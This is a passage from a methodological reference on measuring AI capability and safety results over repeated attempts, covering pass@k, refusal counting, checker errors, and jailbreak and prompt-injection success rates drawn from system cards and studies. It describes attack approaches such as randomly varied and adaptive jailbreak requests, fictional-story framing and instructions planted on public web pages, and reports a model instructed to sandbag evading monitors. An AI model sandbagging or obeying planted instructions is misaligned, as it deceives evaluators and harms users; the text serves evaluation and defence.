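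At the time of that earlier evaluation, no model had completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. The newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in three of ten attempts. The earlier failures showed only that the versions tested until then hadn't succeeded.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes later results from AISI. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts but never completed "Cooling Tower". Mythos Preview can serve as the positive control because it completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. AISI doesn't specify how many attempts Opus 5 had, but if it had ten and a true success rate of 30%, the chance of it failing every time would be 2.8%. However, Mythos Preview's three successes are also consistent with a true rate of 7%, and a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about half the time. AISI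 sensibly draws no strong conclusion about what Opus 5 could do to industrial systems.

A third range, "Doing Life", has no positive control because no model has completed it. Opus 5 got through 22 of the 23 steps, which shows that the range works up to that point. A human expert could check that the last step is possible, but that wouldn't show whether the harness gives a capable model a fair chance at it.

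Some negative conclusions rest on far fewer attempts. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 doesn't reach its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, partly because the model seemed weaker than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 at long research projects. One exercise gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 failed in both its runs, delivering 17 designs in one and none in the other.

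Two failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 78% by the formula above, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't repeated the exercise at scale. The run records add some evidence beyond the count, because Opus 5 got stuck in long rounds of checking its own work both times. Even so, the evidence is weak support for a claim about what the model can't do.

A positive control also gives false reassurance if the new model sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose. A reference model that tries its best can't show whether the new model is trying its best too. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could avoid detection even by monitors designed to catch sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Opus 5.

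### Maximum, median and mean

Once a model has made several attempts, the evaluator has to decide which result to compare with the danger threshold. Suppose an invented test gives scores out of 32, with a threshold of 28, and a model scores 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 29 and 30 in eight runs:

| Result used | Score | Reaches 28? | What reaching the threshold would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 30 | Yes | The model can do it at least once in eight runs |
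| Mean | 18.5 | No | Its average performance is dangerous |
| Median | 16 | No | It does it in about half of its runs or more |

Two of the eight runs reached the threshold. If the true rate is 25%, someone who can try ten times has a 94% chance of at least one dangerous result, even though the median is far below the threshold. The median therefore understates the risk, while the maximum can overstate it because it tends to rise with the number of runs.

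Anthropic uses the median of repeated runs in its test of influence campaigns, in which a model runs fake social media accounts for several simulated weeks. The company ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, up from three times for earlier models. At the hardest level, a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training scored a median of 23.5 out of 32 for discouraging voters and 26.0 for inflaming social divisions. Anthropic judges that the model would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign.

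The median suits a claim about campaigns that run without supervision, since nobody would discard the bad ones. It doesn't show what an operator could achieve by abandoning weak campaigns and starting again. Publishing all eight scores would let readers judge both cases.

In some of its biology tests, Anthropic compares a model's mean score over eight attempts with a threshold. One test asks the model to analyse and design RNA sequences, and uses the 75th percentile and the top score among 57 skilled people as thresholds. Opus 5's mean passed the 75th percentile. One of its eight attempts also beat the top person at predicting the properties of the best sequences, so using the maximum would have made the model look more dangerous. The top person's score is a high bar for a model's mean, because the best of 57 people was probably also lucky.

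For its biology tests in general, Anthropic reports the highest score among several versions of the model saved during training. On one virology task, this gave a score of 0.802 against a threshold of 0.80. Picking the highest score makes a missed danger less likely but a false alarm more likely, which is reasonable for a safety threshold. It is less suitable for comparing models, especially if one had more saved versions.

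Scoring models by their best attempt instead of their average can reverse a ranking. On "Doing Life", Opus 5 made the best single attempt of any model, getting one step further than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, but both Mythos models completed more steps on average.

Astra's results vary in the same way. OpenAI reports a pass@4 of 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the first-attempt score at 88.0%, so Astra would meet a 90% threshold on pass@4 but miss it on the first attempt. The 99.2% is almost certainly the share of tasks that Astra solved at least once. OpenAI's description of its pass@4, "maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", could also mean the score from the best of four complete runs. But on 262 tasks, luck would typically lift that score only about two points above the average, and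 the gap here is 11 points.

Scores with the same name can also follow different rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both report a "Cap" percentage on ExploitBench, the share of 16 steps towards a full attack that a model demonstrates for each of 41 browser flaws. OpenAI combines the steps from five attempts and gives full marks if any attempt takes complete control. Anthropic combines three attempts, chosen at random from five. Opus 5 demonstrated 63% of the steps in an average attempt and 70% when Anthropic combined three attempts. Astra's 100% is much higher, but part of the 30-point gap may come from the different scoring rules.

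### What to do with refusals

A model that refuses a question in a capability test may still be able to answer it. OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80%, based on experts' most common answers. Astra answered 38 correctly, and OpenAI's two published scores imply that it refused or avoided 16 and got six wrong.

| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score |
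|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 38/60 | 63.3% |
| Rerun each one once | About 45/60 | About 75% |
| Leave them out | 38/44 | 86.4% |
| Count them as successes | 54/60 | 90.0% |

The second row is hypothetical and assumes that Astra would answer half of the refused questions on a second try and get them right as often as the questions it didn't refuse. Whether the model passes the threshold depends only on how refusals are treated.

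Evaluators should count refusals as failures when the claim is about the answers an ordinary user gets from a single request. In a capability test, doing so can make a model that has been trained well to refuse look ignorant. Rerunning refused questions imitates a user who asks again, but the evaluator must not rerun wrong answers as well, since a second guess among four options would raise the score. Some models refuse the same question every time, so the evaluator also needs a limit on reruns and a rule for the refusals that remain.

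SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves out refused questions. This assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered, which is doubtful if it refuses the most specialised questions most often. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit. The limit becomes less informative as refusals increase, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's large score increases on some of these tests to safety training rather than greater ability.

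In OpenAI's three other tests at this level, counting refusals as successes instead of failures did not change the outcome. On questions about published laboratory protocols, for instance, Astra scored 41.4% with refusals counted as failures and 45.4% with them counted as successes, both below the 54% threshold. Reporting both scores shows readers when the way refusals are counted affects the outcome.

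A more direct solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to refuse less. Anthropic tested such a version on influence campaign tasks because the released version of Opus 5 refused them, so testing the released version would not have shown whether it could do them.

But the helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. On a test about coronaviruses, it scored 0.45 and the ordinary version scored 0.42. Chance or other effects of the different training could explain such small gaps, and all four scores were well below the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. Evaluators can compare the two versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty to check that the training hasn't weakened the model.

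### How hard to push the model

Many evaluators try to get the best performance they can from a model by using better prompts, more tools, longer runs and extra attempts. The main argument for maximum elicitation is that an evaluation lasts weeks, while users may have years to find better methods. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and expects models would do better with more. If a developer underestimates a model and releases its weights, the developer can't take them back.

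One objection to testing with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker is that no real actor has both. Suppose a model gives a correct laboratory protocol 10% of the time. In 50 attempts, it will produce at least one correct protocol 99.5% of the time. But someone who can't tell which protocols are correct and has the materials to try only three has a 27% chance of success. Anthropic similarly notes about its own tests of attacks on agents that real attackers usually can't make many attempts because each one risks detection.

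This is a good objection to unlimited attempts and perfect checkers, but not to the rest of maximum elicitation. A real attacker may have good tools, a well-built harness or a way around the model's refusals, so an evaluator should include these. Many attempts can also be realistic if failures don't expose the attacker, as when someone tests attacks on their own copy of a browser. But the successes on AISI's ranges are weak evidence about attacks on a defended network, because nobody on the ranges responds when the system detects the agent.

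Evaluators can use both positions by starting with the most generous test. If the model fails that test despite enough attempts, and a positive control succeeds, the model will probably fail under harder conditions too. Running enough attempts may be impractical for long tasks, since 585 attempts at 100 million tokens each would use up to 58.5 billion tokens on one range. If the model succeeds, the evaluator can repeat the test with the number of attempts and the means of checking them that a particular attacker would have. A developer that must decide before the second test finishes should assume that the danger is real.

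## Measuring refusals and attack success over repeated attempts

A model with a dangerous capability may refuse to use it, so developers also test its refusals. As with other scores, the result depends on how many tries evaluators allow and how they count them. It also depends on what the attacker changes between tries.

### Repeating, varying and adapting a request

After a refusal, an attacker can send the same request again, change it at random, or adapt it to the model's earlier replies. Each approach produces a different curve of attack success against number of attempts.

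An unchanged request has the same chance of success on every fresh attempt. Extra attempts then reveal which requests the model occasionally answers, but they never succeed on one that it always refuses. If the attacker makes small random changes to the request each time, one version may work even if the original wording never would. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) used such changes, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend its method as a tougher baseline for new attacks than plain repetition. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next.

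Suppose all three attackers succeed on 1% of requests at the first attempt. The attacker who repeats the original wording has a 2% chance per attempt on half of the requests, and the model always refuses the other half. The attacker who makes random changes has a 1% chance per attempt on every request. The adaptive attacker starts at 1% on every request and gains one percentage point after each failure, up to 10%.

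| Attempts per request | Unchanged request | Random changes | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 43% |
| 100 | 43% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An evaluator couldn't distinguish these attackers with only one attempt per request. Real attacks are less regular, since random changes can make a request unintelligible and an adaptive attacker can pursue an approach that only seemed promising.

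The order of attempts matters for an adaptive attacker. Suppose the attacker makes 100 attempts at one request and only the 90th succeeds. The usual counting method treats the attempts as interchangeable and gives a 10% chance of success within ten, even though the successful attempt drew on 89 earlier replies. An evaluator should instead record whether the attacker succeeded within the first ten attempts. Measuring how much luck affects the result requires rerunning the whole series from the beginning.

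Retrying in the same conversation differs from starting a new one because the earlier refusal stays in the model's context. VentureBeat reports that in a test by Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools, jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of adapting the request.

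### Asking the same thing again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, using four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The rest received the same label every time, usually a refusal.

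The unstable requests were concentrated in a few subjects. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that definition, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Repeated attempts therefore matter most where the model's training leaves it unclear whether to refuse.

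Some of the instability came from the checker. At temperature 0, 81 requests to one model changed label, and the checker alone caused at least nine of those changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, using a different checker raised the share of requests with more than one label from 27% to 32%.

Larsen also found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time across all temperatures. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and ten when pooling results from different temperatures. These sample sizes are large enough to show how the model usually responds, but too small to assess the risk from an attacker who needs only one success. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, three samples have a 27% chance of including a compliant answer, and ten have a 65% chance.

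Nguyen and colleagues ran their October 2026 test of repeated requests to Llama 2-7B, described earlier, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. The share of the 50 requests with at least one success depended heavily on the checker:

| Checker | What it counts as a success | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | The answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
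| Trained classifier | The answer's risk score is above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a larger model | The answer isn't a refusal and is specific and convincing enough | 50% |
| Informal manual review | The reviewer considers the answer a success | About 42% |

The keyword search is the least informative of these because an answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless. In another part of the study, an attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded in 96% of cases according to the keyword search but in 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 were merely the request translated back into English.

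The 50% and 42% figures are more credible, and they don't contradict the earlier baseline test, in which the model received each of 50 requests once and refused them all. If each answer had a 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would succeed at least once in 100 answers. A test of 50 requests with one answer each would still find no successes 71% of the time.

However, a checker that wrongly accepted 0.7% of answers would also reach about 50%. The manual review makes it unlikely that such errors explain the whole result, but it relied on subjective judgement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be incoherent answers that the checker wrongly accepted.

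The study is also too narrow to give a rate for current products, so it doesn't show that half of all harmful requests will eventually succeed against a modern model. Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, the 50 requests come from a single collection, and the researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment.

Results for newer models often leave out the share of harmful requests that get through at least once over repeated attempts, which is the figure a persistent attacker would care about. Anthropic sent 61 malicious coding requests to Claude Opus 5 ten times each, without the extra safeguards that may be present in its products, and the model refused 89% of the time. That means it failed to refuse about 67 times in 610 attempts. Those failures could all come from seven requests, or they could include at least one for each of the 61. The 89% average is therefore consistent with anywhere from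 11% to 100% of the requests getting through at least once.

### When two attack rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires each test to estimate its quantity accurately. To check these conditions, an evaluator has to define what counts as a success, which harmful goals the claim covers, what the attacker can do, and how results from several attempts combine into one result per goal.

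The earlier comparison of a method allowed 392 answers per request with one allowed a single answer fails the first condition. The 392-answer method's inventors had also concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sampling 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for single answers stayed at about 20% in nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with the temperature.

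Both results can be true because, as with capability scores, more requests succeed at least once over many attempts when the same average success rate is spread more evenly across them. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success.

Simply repeating a request can account for much of an elaborate jailbreak's apparent success. A published comparison gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each unmodified request 50 times on Llama 2-7B, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, which used a different checker, the best jailbreak scored 88% and many others scored below 60%.

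The 83% comes from a temperature of 2.0, which is much higher than most people would use. The researchers also found that many of the 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. So 83% is a poor estimate of how dangerous the model is, but the result still shows why a new attack needs to be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this too, along with reporting the single-attempt baseline so that readers can see how much of the gain comes from trying again.

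Their own study shows that the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking. They tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another small open model, with Qwen3-30B as the checker. One attack places the request inside a fictional story, and the other repeatedly rewrites it in response to refusals.

| Attack | Original rules | Success | Revised rules | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | One answer | 32% | Five answers | 66% |
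| Rewriting | Five searches, each with up to five rewrites | 64% | One search with up to five rewrites | 16% |

The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points under the original rules and trailed by 50 under the revised ones. Even with only 50 requests, changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the revised rules gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points as well as fewer answers, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Even with a limit of five answers, rewriting uses more model calls because it also has to revise each request and evaluate the reply.

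A shared attempt budget isn't enough if the checker makes different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the checker reports is, on average,

reported rate = (share of real successes it accepts) × α + (share of failures it accepts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The checker is right 80% of the time on each model, but the measured rates are 60% for the first and 46% for the second. This happens if the checker accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures for the first model, and 76% and 16% for the second. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first model is less safe.

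They also cite a published jailbreak study in which the choice of checker changed which model appeared more vulnerable. With a rule-based checker, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the checker, the rates were 64% and 36%.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found that organisations use different attempt budgets, checkers and assumptions about attackers, which makes models hard to compare across reports.

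### Attempts and scenarios in prompt injection tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In the coding tests, an automated attacker called Shade, built by the security company Gray Swan, tried to plant malicious instructions in 40 scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. These are the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, and without added safeguards. The last column shows the share of scenarios that the attacker would breach if every attempt had the same independent chance of success:

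| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Prediction from equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 (20%) | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 (18%) | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 (58%) | Nearly 100% |

For Opus 5, about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, all of them in 13 scenarios. A persistent attacker breached a third of the scenarios, though the 0.56% alone might suggest that the model is almost immune. Applying the simple formula to the 0.56% gives about twice the actual number of breached scenarios, because the formula ignores that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

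Similar attempt rates can also hide very different weaknesses, as Opus 5's results in three settings show:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) |

The first two settings have almost the same success rate per attempt. But in the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. In a similar scenario, an attacker would have about a 54% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. All 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios, so a developer could start by fixing that one weakness. The coding results suggest a broader problem, since many scenarios had a few successes each.

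In the browser test, attacks succeeded on 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference, but they breached 11 scenarios for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's failures were concentrated in scenarios where the attack worked about four times in ten, while Sonnet 5's were mostly isolated. Sonnet 5 is therefore clearly safer against a single attack, but its advantage nearly disappears when the attacker has ten attempts.

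The Opus 5 card also includes results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and government institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks that people devised in a competition, covering 28 scenarios. The attack success rates given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% within 15, come from this benchmark. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would have been 38%. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, compared with about 3% under the same assumption.

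The size of a model's lead depends on the number of attempts here too. Anthropic says Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked, which is right for 15 attempts. At one attempt, the rounded figures give a ratio of about 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't directly comparable, according to the card, because the model took part in the competition that supplied the attacks.

The IPI attacks are also fixed. The card warns elsewhere that fixed collections can give false reassurance, because a model may resist known attacks and still fall for new ones. Shade is meant to address this, but in the coding tests Anthropic applied it to the new models after it had learned from earlier ones. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself might have breached more than 13 scenarios.

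### Telling a real change from noise

Anthropic repeated the tests with probes, which inspect the material an agent reads and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In the coding tests, the probes reduced Mythos 5's attempt rate from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The two measures therefore suggest opposite conclusions about whether the probes helped.

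The evidence doesn't support either conclusion. The attempt rates represent about 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, and a difference of three is well within ordinary variation. The number of breached scenarios is also unstable, because one lucky attempt out of 200 can change a scenario's result. An attack with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of breaching the scenario within 200 attempts, so two identical runs would give different results for that scenario nearly half the time.

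The two counts can also be compared scenario by scenario. The number of breached scenarios could rise from 8 to 11 with as few as three scenarios changing, all from safe to breached. If the probes had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all three would go in the same direction 25% of the time. If more scenarios changed, a net difference of three would be even less surprising.

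The probes' effect on Opus 5 is much easier to distinguish from chance. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, or from about 45 successes to 14, and the number of breached scenarios fell from 13 to 4. If those four were among the original 13, nine scenarios changed, all from breached to unbreached. If the probes had no effect, nine changes would all go in the same direction only about once in 256 tests.

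Anthropic notes that the computer-use results are noisy. With thinking turned off, Opus 5's per-attempt attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the company added probes, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts. The same caution applies to the Mythos 5 figures. Finding out whether probes help that model would require running the test several times with and without them on the same scenarios, and preferably adding new scenarios.

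### Comparing one system card with the next

A reader who wants to know whether Claude models have become harder to attack might compare the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, published eight months apart. Most of the rules changed in the meantime:

| Test | Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | Opus 5 card, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collected attacks | Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, with 1, 10 and 100 attempts | IPI benchmark, with 1, 10 and 15 attempts |
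| Coding | Success at 1 attempt and within 200 | Average over all attempts, and scenarios breached within 200 |
| Browsing | 100 attempts per environment, with a model as the checker | 10 attempts per scenario, with a program as the checker |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's attack success rates on ART as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The last figure in each card fell from 63% to 2.0%, but 100 attempts would produce a higher rate than 15 even if nothing else had changed. Comparing the single-attempt rates, 4.7% and 0.2%, removes that problem, but the two benchmarks still use different attacks and scenarios.

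The coding results point in the opposite direction. According to Anthropic's earlier card, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in 10% of cases within 200 attempts. For Opus 5, the figure is 33%. The attempt budget is the same, but the difference isn't good evidence that the newer model is weaker, because Shade is designed to keep improving and the later version had trained on more recent models. When Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack in the computer-use test, Anthropic responded by promising to develop stronger ones.

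The single-attempt coding figures differ more subtly in how they were calculated. The 0.3% in the table for Opus 4.5 is the success rate for an attacker with one attempt, while the 0.56% for Opus 5 is an average over all 200 attempts. These would be equivalent if attempts were independent, but an attacker that learns should do better on later attempts than on the first.

The denominator also changed in the browser tests. For Opus 4.5, the company counted successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered, since a model that took a different route through a website might never encounter some of them. For Opus 5, it chose scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack. The new method is better, and so is the new checker, because the old checker sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But each improvement makes the old and new percentages harder to compare.

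Anthropic had good reason to replace the ART benchmark, because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases and the test could no longer distinguish between them. The lower limit of 15 attempts is harder to justify, since it doesn't show how the model would hold up against 100. The company could have reported results for both. Its Shade tests partly make up for this, but they cover other scenarios and don't include competitors' models.

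Readers can make valid comparisons within a card, where the company has tested old and new models under the same rules. On the IPI benchmark, for example, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic still used this benchmark in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, and described the model as its most robust on the test. Readers can also compare models across several releases if the benchmark, attacks, number of attempts and checker all stay the same.

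Critics can question these changes only because Anthropic publishes so much. When VentureBeat compared the cards for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, it found that only Anthropic's showed how success rates changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave benchmark scores, and Google described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. VentureBeat also noted that Anthropic had dropped its measure of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker addresses the model instead of hiding instructions in a document. It considered the reasoning sound but said the change made it harder to compare results between years.

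### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Anthropic describes the assumptions behind its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. Real attackers risk detection with each attempt. They also usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, so they can't practise on it the way the test attacker practises on the scenarios.

This is a good reason not to treat the 33% in the coding tests as the risk to a particular company. Someone who sends malicious documents to one firm may get only a few tries before its staff notice. If successes were no more common early in the series than later, ten attempts would succeed in at most 5.6% of scenarios on average, ten times the single-attempt rate. The true figure would be lower because some scenarios would have more than one success.

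The argument is much weaker for attacks that reach many targets. According to the same card, one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a victim. Each agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt, and no single user sees more than one. If the attack works 0.2% of the time, as single attempts did against Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, a page that 10,000 agents read would compromise 20 of them on average.

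That calculation assumes that the benchmark's attacks resemble those agents meet on real web pages. The benchmark uses attacks that worked on several models, so a typical attacker would probably do worse. Agents that run the same model also tend to react alike, so one page might fool hundreds of them and another none. And once a defender notices a malicious page, a single update to the safeguards could protect every user. But the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are or attack any of them more than once.

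The success rate per attempt is therefore the more useful measure for an attack through a public page, while the share of scenarios breached matters more for a persistent attack on one target. An attacker might also combine the two attacks by testing a page on many agents to see which instructions work, then using the best ones against a chosen target.

The distinction also affects how to read a score of zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic obtained this result with its strongest safeguards on and ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 attempts in total. If those attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.23% per attempt. An attacker targeting one user would then be unlikely to succeed in a few tries, but a page that 10,000 agents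 read could still compromise as many as 23 of them.

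## Reporting results and checking other people's claims

Anthropic reported no successful browser attacks and published the number of scenarios and attempts, so readers can work out how much risk the result does not rule out. Many reports omit such numbers, and existing guidance asks for only some of them.

### What existing guidance asks for

The most detailed standard for dangerous-capability reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. On each criterion, a developer earns half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for giving more detail.

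For elicitation, a developer must at least list the methods used in each evaluation, covering the prompts, tools, harness and sampling method, such as best-of-n selection. Full credit also requires the limits on time or tokens and settings such as temperature. For results, the developer must at least report a suitable summary, such as the mean or maximum, with a measure of uncertainty. Only full credit requires the number of runs, so a developer can meet these minimums without stating how many attempts produced the score.

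One of the standard's model answers has a related problem, because it discloses extra tries but not how many questions received them. In the example, an invented developer generates five answers per question and keeps the highest-scoring one, then allows up to three more tries on questions with low scores. If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% with five tries and 57% with eight. A sample results table elsewhere in the standard labels its highest score "Best-of-5". That score is 11 points above the one in the previous row, but it was also produced under a higher resource limit, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from selection.

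For attack tests, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting results at attempt budgets chosen in advance. In their review, they recorded the target model, checker, attacker's access and attempt budget for each attack result when the study reported them. They didn't treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the budget or checker was unclear. Choosing the budget in advance is good advice, but it leaves open how large the budget should be.

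More general guidance treats repeated attempts mainly as a way to reduce noise. The US standards agency's announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes its January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, as preliminary and voluntary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of trials per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asks evaluators only to "consider" publishing results for each task. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a model that always fails the same tasks, which users can learn to avoid, can have the same average as one that fails unpredictably. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft also covers agents' token, time and cost budgets and the conditions for stopping a run.

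The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, builds on the NIST draft in *Best Practice* (2026). This document goes further than the draft, recommending that evaluators run several trials per task, document how they combine the results, and record the settings they tried and discarded. But it doesn't cover agent tests or attempts to break safeguards, where the number of attempts often matters most. Guidance on dangerous capabilities is also still developing. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

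The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. They may show compliance by other means, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that risk assessment should consider the computing resources available when a model is in use. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. An evaluator could hardly do that without considering retries, but the elicitation rules don't set a number of attempts or specify which score to report.

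### What developers report in practice

There is little evidence on whether developers follow the STREAM standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, but all three came out before the standard did, so the comparison can only serve as a baseline for later studies. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic reported some pass@5 results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least one developer has published scores for repeated attempts in dangerous-capability tests.

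Research papers have similar gaps. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* because papers gave different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Readers couldn't tell whether the harness, the sampling settings or the choice of tasks explained the difference.

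Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. They measured what companies promise rather than how they report attempts, but the two are connected because a promise to act when a model passes a threshold would be easier to enforce if it named the attempt budget. Under a California law, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

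### A minimum report

The minimum report below is this reference's own proposal, though several items have precedents. STREAM covers the number of runs, and Ulurmak and Kurban cover attempt budgets. Irregular proposed reporting the cost of failed runs, Kaur argued for positive controls, and Chouldechova and colleagues argued for a baseline with equal attempts. The new part is treating every item as a condition for making a claim.

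| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| What starts and ends an attempt, and what feedback the model gets | Hidden retries can make several tries look like one |
| The attempt budget (k) and the recorded attempts (n), both fixed beforehand | An evaluator who chooses k afterwards can choose the most flattering one |
| The success rate per attempt, and the success curve up to k | Rankings can reverse as attempts are added |
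| Successes and attempts for each task | Readers can calculate other scores and see where the successes cluster |
| Stopping and selection rules, with the number of candidates | Stopping at a success or keeping the best result can raise the score |
| The checker and its error rates | Over many attempts, false successes can outnumber real ones |
| Excluded and rerun attempts for each model, with reasons | Rerunning only the failures gives a model extra tries |
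| The total cost in tokens and money, including failures | The price shows who could afford the result |
| Intervals, and whether they apply to new tasks | A small difference may be luck |
| Equal budgets and the same checker in comparisons | Extra attempts can make one model or attack look better |
| **For a capability claim:** the success rate of a positive control | It shows whether the test can detect the capability |
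| **For a capability claim:** after a null result, the highest plausible chance of success within k attempts | Ten failures and a thousand failures are very different evidence |
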